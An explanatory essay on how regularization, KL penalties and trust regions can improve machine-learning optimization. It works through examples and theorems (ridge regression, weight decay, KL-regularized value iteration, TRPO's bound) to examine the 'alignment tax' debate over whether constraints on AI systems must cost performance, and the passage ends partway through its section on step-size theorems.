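# How regularization, KL penalties and trust regions can make optimization work better

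## The claim, and how a constraint can help at all

Regularization, KL penalties and trust regions are restrictions on how engineers train machine-learning models. Training is a form of optimization in which a program, the optimizer, adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to raise the model's score on some measure, the training objective. Regularization is any added penalty or restriction that favours some solutions for reasons other than their score on that objective, such as having small parameters. A KL penalty lowers a model's score in proportion to how far its behaviour has moved from that of a fixed earlier model. A trust region caps how much the model may change in a single update. Engineers adopted all three because models trained with them were often better.

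### The price of alignment

Much writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, assumes that safety requires a sacrifice, commonly that making a system safer makes it weaker. This sacrifice is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as what ensuring alignment takes beyond building an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computing power, money and lost performance. The loss of performance can range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to all of it.

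In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on the alignment of OpenAI's early language models, describes three disadvantages of aligning a model. The performance tax is any drop in capability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is the staff time, computing power and payments for human feedback that alignment requires, and the time-to-deployment tax is the months of delay it adds. Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

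Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the same assumption in its model of how AI companies behave. In this model, developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Better techniques provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, but developers still have to give up some usefulness to gain safety.

The opposing claim is that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post of September 2024, argues largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. RLHF made models less toxic and far more useful, and even companies with little interest in safety adopted it. Other writers point out that restrictions unrelated to safety often improve results in machine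 learning. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* reports that the model with the lowest error on new data is, in practice, almost always a large one with suitable regularization. The dial is a bad picture if restriction in general tends to help. But restriction may help only under particular conditions, and then anyone who wants to keep a powerful AI system under control has to ask whether the restrictions needed for control meet those conditions.

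### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Most of the disputed cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward, a number that scores each attempt. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy is the neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token.

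The reward an optimizer maximizes is often a proxy for what its designers want. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the policy then trains against the reward model's score. That score is the proxy reward. It only approximates the true reward, which is how good the answers actually are. Overoptimization begins at the point in training where the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward starts to fall.

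Two other policies matter besides the one in training. The reference policy is a fixed model, usually the one that training started from. The sampling policy is the recent version of the policy in training that produced the data for the current update, so it changes as training proceeds.

To say how far one policy has moved from another takes a measure of difference between probability distributions, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

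$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats}.$$

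Swapping the two distributions changes the sum to 0.511 nats, so the measure depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and it grows quickly when $P$ puts weight on something to which $Q$ gives almost no probability. If the reference had given answer A a probability of only 0.01, the same trained policy's divergence from it would be 3.82 nats.

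For a language model nobody can sum over all possible answers, so engineers estimate the divergence from samples. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, gives the recipe: let the current policy write an answer, compute the log-probability of that answer under the policy and under the reference, and subtract. Averaged over many answers, the difference approximates the KL divergence. The training objective then becomes

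$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ a coefficient that sets the price of a nat. Since the samples come from the policy itself, the penalty bites where the policy writes things that the reference model would hardly ever have written.

### A limit and a price

A designer who wants to keep the policy near the reference could also set a hard limit: maximize the reward, but stay within $\delta$ nats. The two formulations are close relatives. Ma (2025), in *Deep Learning Book Chapter 7.2*, sets them side by side for regularization in general, and the link between them is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that converts a limit into a price. Instead of forbidding divergences above $\delta$, one maximizes

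$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\delta\right)$$

and chooses $\beta$ so that the best policy lands exactly on the limit. The term $\beta\delta$ is a constant and has no influence on which policy is best, so what remains is the KL penalty.

In the two-answer example, a limit and a penalty can lead to the same policy. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so that the expected reward equals the probability $p$ of answering A. Under a limit of 0.368 nats from the fifty-fifty reference, the best policy has $p=0.9$, as computed above. Under a penalty, the best policy is the one at which a small increase in $p$ raises the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount, which happens when $1=\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p=0.9$ the logarithm is $\ln 9\approx 2.197$, so $\beta\approx 0.455$ gives the same policy as the limit.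 The multiplier $\beta$ is also the rate at which the expected reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly, about 0.455 per nat.

The match holds only for one scale of reward. If A suddenly earns 2, the policy under the limit stays at 0.9, while the policy under the unchanged penalty moves to about 0.988, some 0.63 nats from the reference. A fixed price on drift does not fix the amount of drift. For this reason the first work to apply RLHF to language models, as Lambert recounts, chose a target divergence and let a small controller chase it: $\beta$ rose when the policy was further out than the target and fell when it was closer in, by at most 2% at each adjustment. That turns a penalty back into something like a limit. (With neural networks the correspondence is looser than in the example, because an optimizer may reach different solutions under the two formulations even when the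 numbers match.)

### Why a constraint should never help

There is a simple argument that none of this can improve anything. Let $S$ be the set of all solutions, $C$ the part of it that a constraint leaves open, and $f$ the objective. Then

$$\max_{x\in C} f(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in S} f(x),$$

because the best member of $C$ is also a member of $S$. At best the constraint makes no difference. A commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* made the same point about agents: one that pursues goal A will achieve less of A if it must also serve goal B.

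The inequality is true, but it compares the exact maxima of one fixed function. A constraint can therefore help only where training differs from this, and it can do so in four ways.

**Limited data.** The optimizer sees only an estimate of the objective, computed from a finite sample, and can raise that estimate by fitting chance patterns in the sample. A student who memorizes the answers to ten old exams does worse on the eleventh than one who learned a rule that gets a few of the old questions wrong. The *Weight Decay* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the readings of two thermometers, hung side by side, are the inputs to a prediction. A model with weights 1 and 1 adds the readings. A model with weights 501 and −499 gives the same prediction when the thermometers agree, but a disagreement of a tenth of a degree shifts its output by about 50.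 If the disagreements in a small training sample line up with the noise in the answers, ordinary least squares will choose the large weights to fit the sample slightly better. A penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for the first model and 500,002 for the second, reverses the choice and barely worsens the fit.

Optimizers rarely have access to the whole objective. They measure its slope at the current point and extrapolate, which is usually more accurate for short steps than for long ones. Take the function $f(x)=-x^2$, whose maximum is at 0, and start at $x=1$, where the slope is −2. For a move of 0.2 towards zero, the predicted gain is 0.4 and the actual gain is 0.36. For a move of 2.2, the predicted gain is 4.4, but the move overshoots to −1.2 and the result is a loss of 0.44. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because the data for each update come from the sampling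 policy and become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently.

**The objective itself is sometimes wrong**, and no amount of data of the same kind will correct it. A call centre that pays by the number of calls completed will serve its customers better if it also forbids staff to hang up first. Research on fair classification contains a close parallel to the dispute over whether constraints can help. Blum and Stangl (2020) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under several models of biased training data, requiring a classifier to accept qualified members of each group at equal rates recovers the most accurate classifier for the undistorted population. This contradicts a general belief, described by Sharma and Deshpande (2024) in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the biased data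 was a proxy for accuracy on real people, and the constraint happened to correct the proxy's particular defect, which a constraint that did not fit the defect would not have been guaranteed to do.

An objective can score many solutions equally even when they differ in ways that matter. Suppose we train a language model only on arithmetic problems. It gets the same reward whether it keeps or loses its ability to write French, as long as its arithmetic is equally good. A penalty on drift from the original model favours keeping the French, and need not make the arithmetic worse. An early draft of the Goodfellow textbook's chapter, *Regularization of Deep or Distributed Models*, lists this among the ordinary uses of regularization, because some problems have no single solution until we add a penalty or constraint.

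These explanations overlap in practice (the two thermometer models are nearly tied on the training data), but they differ on when a constraint should stop helping. Help that comes from limited data should fade as data accumulate, and help that comes from a flawed objective should fade as the measure improves. If the constraint helps by choosing between solutions that the objective scores equally, the benefit should vanish once the objective covers what it had left out. Only a local approximation allows the constrained run to end with a higher score on the objective both runs were optimizing, and that benefit should disappear if the approximation were accurate over larger steps.

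The predictions matter for the dispute about control. A rule that an AI agent must ask a person before it spends money limits the plans it can choose from. The rule may well improve the results if the agent's goal poorly represents what its owner wants. But if the goal is right and the agent plans well, the inequality applies in full, so the rule can't improve the results and may make them worse.

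### What "better" can mean

Claims that a constraint "works better" conflate three different results. The final model may earn a higher true reward. Training may be more reliable, so that fewer runs collapse and the outcome depends less on luck or careful supervision. Training may also reach the same quality with fewer samples. In Leike's terms, a higher true reward is a negative performance tax, while more reliable training and the use of fewer samples mostly reduce the cost and duration of development.

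A demonstration in Dive into Deep Learning shows that the measured benefit of a penalty can depend on when the unpenalized model is evaluated. It fits a model with 200 weights to 300 noisy examples, with and without a penalty on the squared weights, and measures the error on 1,000 fresh examples. The book runs this test in four software frameworks. Without the penalty, the error reached a low of between 0.81 and 1.03 within the first three passes over the data, then rose to between 1.08 and 1.80 after fifty passes. (A model that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer would score about 1.5.) With the penalty, the error finished between 0.75 and 1.04. The penalty therefore cut the error at the end of training by 30 to 46%, but compared with the unpenalized model at its best, it gained very little and did slightly worse in one framework. The book acknowledges this and describes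 the practical difference as stability. The penalized model stays good however long training lasts, whereas the other must be stopped at a point that can't be identified from the training error. The test also favored the penalty somewhat, because the data were synthetic and a suitable penalty strength could be computed from the true size of the weights, which is unknown in a real problem.

A constraint can make training more reliable but lower the reward, so whether it "works" depends on which result one has in mind. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version of the recipe left it out.

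### The destination and the step

A KL penalty toward a reference policy restricts where training can end up. In the two-answer example with $\beta\approx0.455$, moving the policy beyond 0.9 lowers the objective, because past that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. This holds no matter how many updates follow. Weight penalties also restrict where training can end up, since they change which solution is best.

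A trust region limits only the size of each update. Suppose the same policy starts at fifty-fifty with no penalty, and each update can move it at most 0.01 nats from the previous version. Seven updates can raise one of its two probabilities above 0.9, which puts the policy more than 0.368 nats from the start. The seven limits sum to only 0.07 nats, but the KL divergence between the first and last policies can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive ones. More updates can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired, so the trust region slows the policy's change without restricting where it can end up.

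Arguments about the alignment tax tend to group trust regions with penalties toward a reference policy, because both often use KL divergence and both are called regularization. A trust region can help by keeping each update where a local approximation is accurate, without restricting what the finished model can do. Its success is therefore weak evidence that we can limit an AI system's final behavior without making it perform worse. A penalty toward a reference policy does limit the finished model, so it is closer to control. According to Lambert, recent training of language models that use tools has been moving away from such penalties and towards limits on drift from the sampling policy.

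## Theorems and tests on learning from limited data

When data are scarce, a deliberately biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1, and we have one measurement of it with a noise variance of 1. If we report the measurement unchanged, our reports will be right on average, with an expected squared error of 1. If we halve the measurement before reporting it, our reports will average 0.5, and this bias of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the expected squared error. Halving also cuts the variance to a quarter, which contributes another 0.25. The total is 0.5, half the expected squared error of the unbiased reports.

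More generally, we can multiply the average of $n$ measurements by a factor $c$. If the true value is $\mu$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-c)^2\mu^2+c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. The best factor is $c=\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2/n)$, which is 0.5 for a single measurement. For a hundred measurements it is 0.990, and the best shrinkage lowers the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Anyone who went on halving with a hundred measurements would have an error of 0.2525, some 25 times that of the plain average.

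The best factor depends on the true value, which we don't know. Halving a single measurement helps if the true value lies between about −1.73 and 1.73 and hurts outside that range. At a true value of 3, halving raises the error from 1 to 2.5. Shrinking toward zero therefore helps when the true value is close to zero compared with the noise. The benefit of a penalty that pulls a policy toward a reference policy similarly depends on how close the reference is to the best policy.

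### Ridge regression, weight decay and early stopping

Ridge regression applies the same idea to a prediction from many inputs. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of the training examples, $y$ the answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When we estimate a single mean, this formula divides the sum of the measurements by $n+\lambda$ instead of $n$. With $\lambda=1$ it halves a single measurement and multiplies the average of a hundred by 0.990, so one value of $\lambda$ is best in both cases. The squared errors add up as data arrive while the penalty stays the same size, and the penalty's influence fades without any adjustment.

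Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a general version for $d$ uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs with equal variance. The best penalty is $\lambda=d\sigma^2/\|w^*\|^2$, where $w^*$ are the true weights, and it doesn't depend on the number of examples. It is positive whenever the data contain noise, so in this setting some shrinkage always beats none. Engineers don't know $\sigma^2$ or $w^*$, so they try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that predicts best on data held back from training.

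In neural networks the usual counterpart is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as a penalty on squared weights, because the slope of the penalty is proportional to the weight. Early stopping has a similar effect without any penalty: engineers end training before the model has fitted the data completely. Start an estimate at zero, take one step that covers half the distance to a single measurement, stop there, and the result is the halved measurement again. In a model with many weights, both methods hold the fit back most in the directions about which the data are least informative, though not by exactly the same amounts. (Researchers have also used early stopping to describe what a KL penalty does in RLHF.)

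Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to explain when regularization removes double descent, in which a model's error on new data can fall as the model grows, peak around the size at which it can just fit the training set exactly, and then fall again. Adding training data can cause a similar peak. In their example, a regression with 500 inputs and no penalty predicts worse as the number of training examples approaches 500. Near that point, some combinations of the inputs hardly vary across the training set, and least squares divides the noise by that small variation. If a combination's squared values add up to only 0.01 over the training set, the example's noise variance of 0.25 means that combination adds 25 to the expected squared error, although the squared length of the true weight vector is only 1. With the best penalty, 125 in this case, it adds 0.002, about as much as if we had ignored that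 combination.

They proved that with the best penalty, extra data never raise the expected error. They proved the same for larger models in a related setting, where each model sees a random projection of the inputs. The proofs assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without such assumptions, more data can hurt even under the best ridge penalty, as they showed by constructing a case with inputs that are not normally distributed and noise that varies from example to example. Their experiments with convolutional networks, a type of network for images, nevertheless showed the same smoothing effect as the theorem.

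### Weight decay in language models

Researchers dispute whether weight decay works this way in today's large networks. A language model that sees each piece of text once has little opportunity to memorize it, yet engineers still apply weight decay. In addition, many layers are followed by normalization, which rescales their output to a standard size. Halving the weights of such a layer leaves the normalized output unchanged, so smaller weights don't make the model simpler. They do increase the effect of later updates, because an update of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. On this view, weight decay mainly adjusts the effective learning rate and helps more with optimization than with scarce data.

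The classical account predicts that the best amount of weight decay should rise sharply when a large model trains repeatedly on a small collection of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. They did so because they expect such conditions to become normal. They note that the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%.

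With the customary weight decay of 0.1, rereading the text helped at first and then made predictions on held-out text worse. Larger models didn't solve the problem. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. When they tuned weight decay as well, the best values were 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. That is up to 32 times the usual setting. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, then fell with every increase in size. They fitted the curve

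$$\text{loss}\approx 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters, which gives about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. The limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is an extrapolation from four sizes with three fitted constants. It varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, but that only addresses chance variation, and the curve could still bend at sizes nobody has trained. The reversal between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and its disappearance under stronger weight decay, don't depend on the extrapolation.

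Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. As the number of models grows, the loss of this ensemble approaches an estimated 3.34, below the limit for a single model of any size. When they tuned the models for the ensemble rather than for individual use, the best models had less weight decay and more passes over the data, and the estimate fell to 3.27. This fits the trade-off between bias and variance, because averaging already removes much of the variance, leaving less reason to accept bias to reduce it. Kim and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that models which overfit more may learn different aspects of the data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

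Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect on overfitting more directly. They modelled the harm from repeating data as an extra term in the loss with a single coefficient, and found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut that coefficient by about 70%. Together the two studies are good evidence that weight decay works as a classical regularizer when data repeat. They don't establish what the usual weight decay of 0.1 does when a model trains on all its data only once.

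The exact numbers may not carry over to other training recipes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) showed that batch size, the number of examples used for each update, materially changes how well a model can do on repeated data, and that earlier work had explored it too little. The best settings can also require so many successive updates that training becomes impractically slow. The experiments used dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction. According to the paper, models that activate only part of the network for each token may behave differently.

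How much shrinkage helps depends on how much data there is relative to the size of the model. If computing power keeps growing faster than the supply of text, strong regularization will become more useful for pretraining. Restricting the model in this way does make it more capable, but it works by limiting what the model learns from chance patterns, and it gives designers no particular control over what the model does.

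### How a KL penalty averages out errors

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate Q-values from trial data. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward after taking it, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Rewards therefore matter over roughly $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is called the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps.

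One standard algorithm, value iteration, improves these estimates in rounds. In each round it chooses a policy that favors actions with high estimates, then revises the estimates by looking one step further ahead. Each revision introduces some error. Without a constraint, the policy always takes the action whose latest estimate is highest, so a single large error can change its choice.

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, analyzed what happens when each new policy pays a penalty for its KL divergence from the policy of the round before. In every state, the new policy maximizes

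$$\sum_a p(a)\,q_k(a)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the latest estimate of the Q-values, $\pi_k$ the previous policy and $\eta$ the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential factor, $\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\pi_k(a)\,e^{q_k(a)/\eta}$. The previous policy arose in the same way from the one before it, so if training starts with equal probabilities,

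$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j(a)\Big).$$

The penalty refers only to the previous policy, but it makes the new policy depend on the sum of all the estimates so far. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that sum.

Suppose action A's true advantage over B is 0.2, and three successive rounds estimate it at 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. An unconstrained algorithm now chooses B, because the latest estimate favors B. The penalized policy uses the sum of the three estimates, 0.4. With $\eta=0.2$, the odds for A are $e^{0.4/0.2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the policy takes A with probability 0.88.

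Vieillard and colleagues turned this into a bound on how far the policy after $k$ rounds falls short of the best one. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the error of round $j$, and let the double bars stand for the largest value over all states and actions. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$H\,\Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty+\frac{C}{k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $k$. The corresponding bound without the penalty grows with $H^2$ and contains the sizes of the errors, which cannot cancel. With a horizon of 100 and errors of 0.01 in every round, it is of the order of 100, as much as a policy could earn in total if the reward is at most 1 per step. The penalized bound is of the order of 1 even if all the errors point the same way. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their average after 100 rounds is typically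 about 0.001, and the first term of the bound falls to about 0.1.

If its estimates were perfect, the algorithm would do better without the penalty, as one would expect, since a constrained maximum can't exceed an unconstrained one. The penalized algorithm's shortfall would shrink in proportion to $1/k$, and the unpenalized one's in proportion to $\gamma^k$. After 1,000 rounds with $\gamma=0.99$, the first factor is 0.001 and the second about 0.00004.

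The theorem assumes that the algorithm can compute each penalized policy exactly, which it generally can't when a neural network represents the policy. The theorem also doesn't show that errors cancel, since an estimate that is too high in every round stays too high in the average. One reviewer pointed out, in comments published on NeurIPS's page for *Leverage the Average* (2020), that if the errors form a martingale, roughly meaning that past errors don't predict the next one, the average error goes to zero and the policy converges to the best one. The reviewer also thought the paper's experiments, which did include neural networks, covered too few environments.

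There are good reasons to doubt that errors are so well behaved in practice. Engineers usually start each round from the previous round's network and train it on largely the same stored data, so successive errors should resemble each other. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, checked this on two small control problems, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They used versions with few enough states that a computer can work out the true Q-values. In each round they trained a network for 5,000 steps to estimate those values, then compared the largest error of the latest estimate with that of a weighted average of recent estimates. Over 50 random seeds, the average became more accurate than the latest estimate as the rounds went on. In their version of the algorithm, the weights of older estimates decline by about 3% a round, so the average mostly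 reflects the last few dozen estimates.

This confirms that errors cancel with neural networks, though only on two toy problems and in a supplement that the journal's reviewers may not have examined. The cancellation is central to the theory. Davey and colleagues note that an earlier analysis, which considered only the worst possible size of the errors, concluded that using no penalty was best for both speed and the final result.

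They also tested whether storing more estimates improves play. Their algorithm, StaQ, stores its last $M$ networks and acts on their weighted average. With $M=1$, the KL penalty disappears and only a bonus for random behavior remains. In tests with 20 seeds per game on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, performance rose almost steadily with $M$, and storing 300 networks was practically as good as storing all of them. With $M=1$, training was sometimes unstable and collapsed.

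But StaQ failed to learn the ordinary version of the car problem. The bonus for randomness pulled the policy toward choosing all actions equally often, and such a policy never reached the goal in 5 million steps. The algorithm therefore received no reward to learn from, and averaging could not supply information missing from the data. It succeeded once Davey and colleagues made it repeat each action for several steps while exploring.

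### When the penalty changes the target

The penalty in these results moves along with the policy and so, like a trust region, leaves the destination open. A penalty toward a fixed reference policy also speeds up learning, but in a different sense. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples a learner needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value of the penalized objective. Up to logarithmic and constant factors, and a small fixed cost, the number is

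$$\frac{K H^3}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)},$$

where $K$ is the number of combinations of state and action, $H$ the effective horizon and $\beta$ the coefficient of the penalty. Liu also proved that no algorithm can do better, provided the required accuracy isn't too loose.

For a problem with 100 combinations, a horizon of 10 and rewards of at most 1 per step, reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon=0.01$ takes on the order of a billion samples without a penalty and 100 million with $\beta=0.1$. For an accuracy of 0.001, the figures are 100 billion and 1 billion. Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples without the penalty and ten times as many with it, as long as $\epsilon$ stays below $\beta$.

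This is because a penalized policy responds gradually to errors. Suppose two actions are nearly equal in value and the learner misjudges the difference between them by 0.01. An unpenalized learner may switch entirely to the worse action, losing up to 0.01. A penalized learner with $\beta=0.1$ shifts its probabilities only slightly and loses about 0.0001 on the penalized objective. Halving the misjudgment halves the unpenalized learner's loss but quarters the penalized learner's. In Liu's simulations of a small problem with a horizon of 40, the loss fell at the slower rate while samples were few, then switched to the faster rate at the point the theory predicted.

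However, the comparison uses different standards. In the penalized case, the learner only has to match the best policy under the penalty, which may earn much less reward than the best policy without it. Liu shows that this gap can be as large as $\beta H\ln A$ when the reference policy chooses equally among $A$ actions. With four actions, a horizon of 10 and $\beta=0.1$, the gap can reach 1.39 out of a total reward of at most 10. A learner who uses the penalty only to solve the original problem to within 0.01 would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.0007. That is below $\epsilon$, so the formula returns to $KH^3/\epsilon^2$ and the learner again needs a billion samples.

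In the same example with a very strong penalty ($\beta=12{,}500$), the reference policy is already within 0.01 of the best value of the penalized objective. The learner needs no data to get that close, because the penalty for almost any change outweighs the benefit.

Liu's results hold for problems small enough to list in a table, with known rewards and a simulator that the learner can query in any state. They don't cover neural networks or the difficulty of finding informative states. Within those limits, they show that the faster rate is useful only to designers who want the penalized policy itself, perhaps because the reward is a poor proxy. If the reward is right, a fixed reference speeds up learning only by setting an easier target.

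## Theorems on the size of a step

Limiting the size of each step can help even when the optimizer knows the objective exactly. One example is Newton's method, a standard way to minimize a function. It computes the slope and curvature at the current point, fits a parabola to them, and moves to its lowest point.

The function $f(x)=\sqrt{1+x^2}$ has its only minimum at 0, where it equals 1. Newton's method subtracts the slope divided by the curvature, which is $x(1+x^2)$, so it moves from $x$ to $x-x(1+x^2)=-x^3$. Starting from 2, the sequence is 2, −8, 512, and each later step lands even farther from the minimum. The parabola fitted at 2 has a value of about −2.24 at −8, but the function's actual value there is 8.06.

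If every step is capped at a length of 1, the sequence runs 2, 1, 0 and stops, because the slope at 0 is zero. For the first step, the parabola predicts a value of 1.39, and the actual value is 1.41. The cap keeps the method where the parabola is accurate and does not move the minimum.

A cap of 1 happens to suit this function, but practical trust-region methods adjust the cap as they go. They compare the improvement predicted by the approximation with the actual improvement, widening the region when the two agree and shrinking it when they don't. The University of Oxford lecture slides *Trust-region methods for unconstrained optimization* prove that, for smooth functions, a general method of this kind converges from any starting point.

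Kenneth Levenberg published an early version in 1944, and Donald Marquardt rediscovered it in 1963. Their algorithm fits curves to data by choosing the step $d$ that minimizes

$$\|F+Jd\|^2+\lambda\|d\|^2,$$

where $F$ holds the current errors and $J$ the rates at which they change with the parameters. This is the formula for ridge regression with the step in place of the weights. Ridge regression pulls the answer itself toward zero and so changes which answer is best. Levenberg and Marquardt's penalty pulls only the step toward zero, and once no small change reduces the squared error, $d=0$ is the solution whatever the value of $\lambda$. *A review of trust region algorithms for optimization* points out that the same step also solves a problem with a hard limit on the length of $d$, so this too is a case where a price and a limit are interchangeable.

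### Data from the wrong states

In reinforcement learning, the local approximation comes from the sampling policy's data. The data show how well actions turned out in the states that policy visited, when it also chose all the later actions. A new policy visits different states and chooses different actions in them.

Suppose a cook makes soup in two stages and can add a spoonful of salt at each. Unsalted soup earns a reward of 0, one spoonful earns 1, and two spoonfuls earn −3. The sampling policy adds no salt, but occasional trials have shown that a spoonful at either stage, on its own, raises the reward by 1. A new policy adds salt with probability $p$ at each stage, without tasting. Adding up the measured gains gives a predicted reward of $2p$, whereas the expected reward is actually

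$$2p(1-p)-3p^2=2p-5p^2.$$

At $p=0.1$, the predicted reward is 0.20 and the actual reward is 0.15. The actual reward is highest at $p=0.2$. An optimizer that maximized the predicted reward would choose $p=1$, where the prediction is 2 and the actual reward is −3. More trials of one spoonful at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them adds salt to soup that already has some.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, its total reward discounted by $\gamma$. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ minus the average Q-value of the actions $\pi$ takes there. Then for any new policy $\pi'$ (leaving out a scaling factor they used),

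$$\eta(\pi')=\eta(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that the new policy produces. The proof is a cancellation. On average, an action's advantage equals the reward it brings, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Summed over a whole run, every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

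The formula gives the right answer for the soup. A second spoonful has an advantage of −4 because it lowers the reward from 1 to −3. The new policy adds that second spoonful with probability $p^2$. The first stage contributes $p$ and the second contributes $p(1-p)-4p^2$, for a total of $2p-5p^2$.

To use this performance difference identity, one would need to know which states the new policy will visit, and nobody has those data before trying it. Reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore maximize a surrogate, which keeps the new policy's choices but weights them by the old policy's states:

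$$L_\pi(\pi')=\eta(\pi)+\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy, with later visits discounted. At $\pi'=\pi$ the surrogate equals the return and has the same slope, so a small enough step that raises one raises the other. For larger steps, *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that one policy's Q-values predict another's performance well when the two policies visit similar states.

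Kakade and Langford derived a safe step size for a new policy that follows a candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Let $R$ be the largest possible reward per step and $\mathbb{A}$ the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. Setting $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees that the average reward per step rises by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the candidate's average advantage is a tenth of the largest reward, $\alpha$ is 0.00025. The new policy then follows the candidate on an average of one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is about an eighth of one percent of the largest reward.

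### The bound behind TRPO

A network can't easily represent such mixtures, which grow by one policy with every update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies. Their algorithm, TRPO, takes its name from the paper. They measured the difference between two policies by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in the actions' probabilities. If $\alpha$ is its largest value over all states, then drawing both policies' actions from suitably matched random numbers makes them disagree on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of decisions. The theorem is

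$$\eta(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

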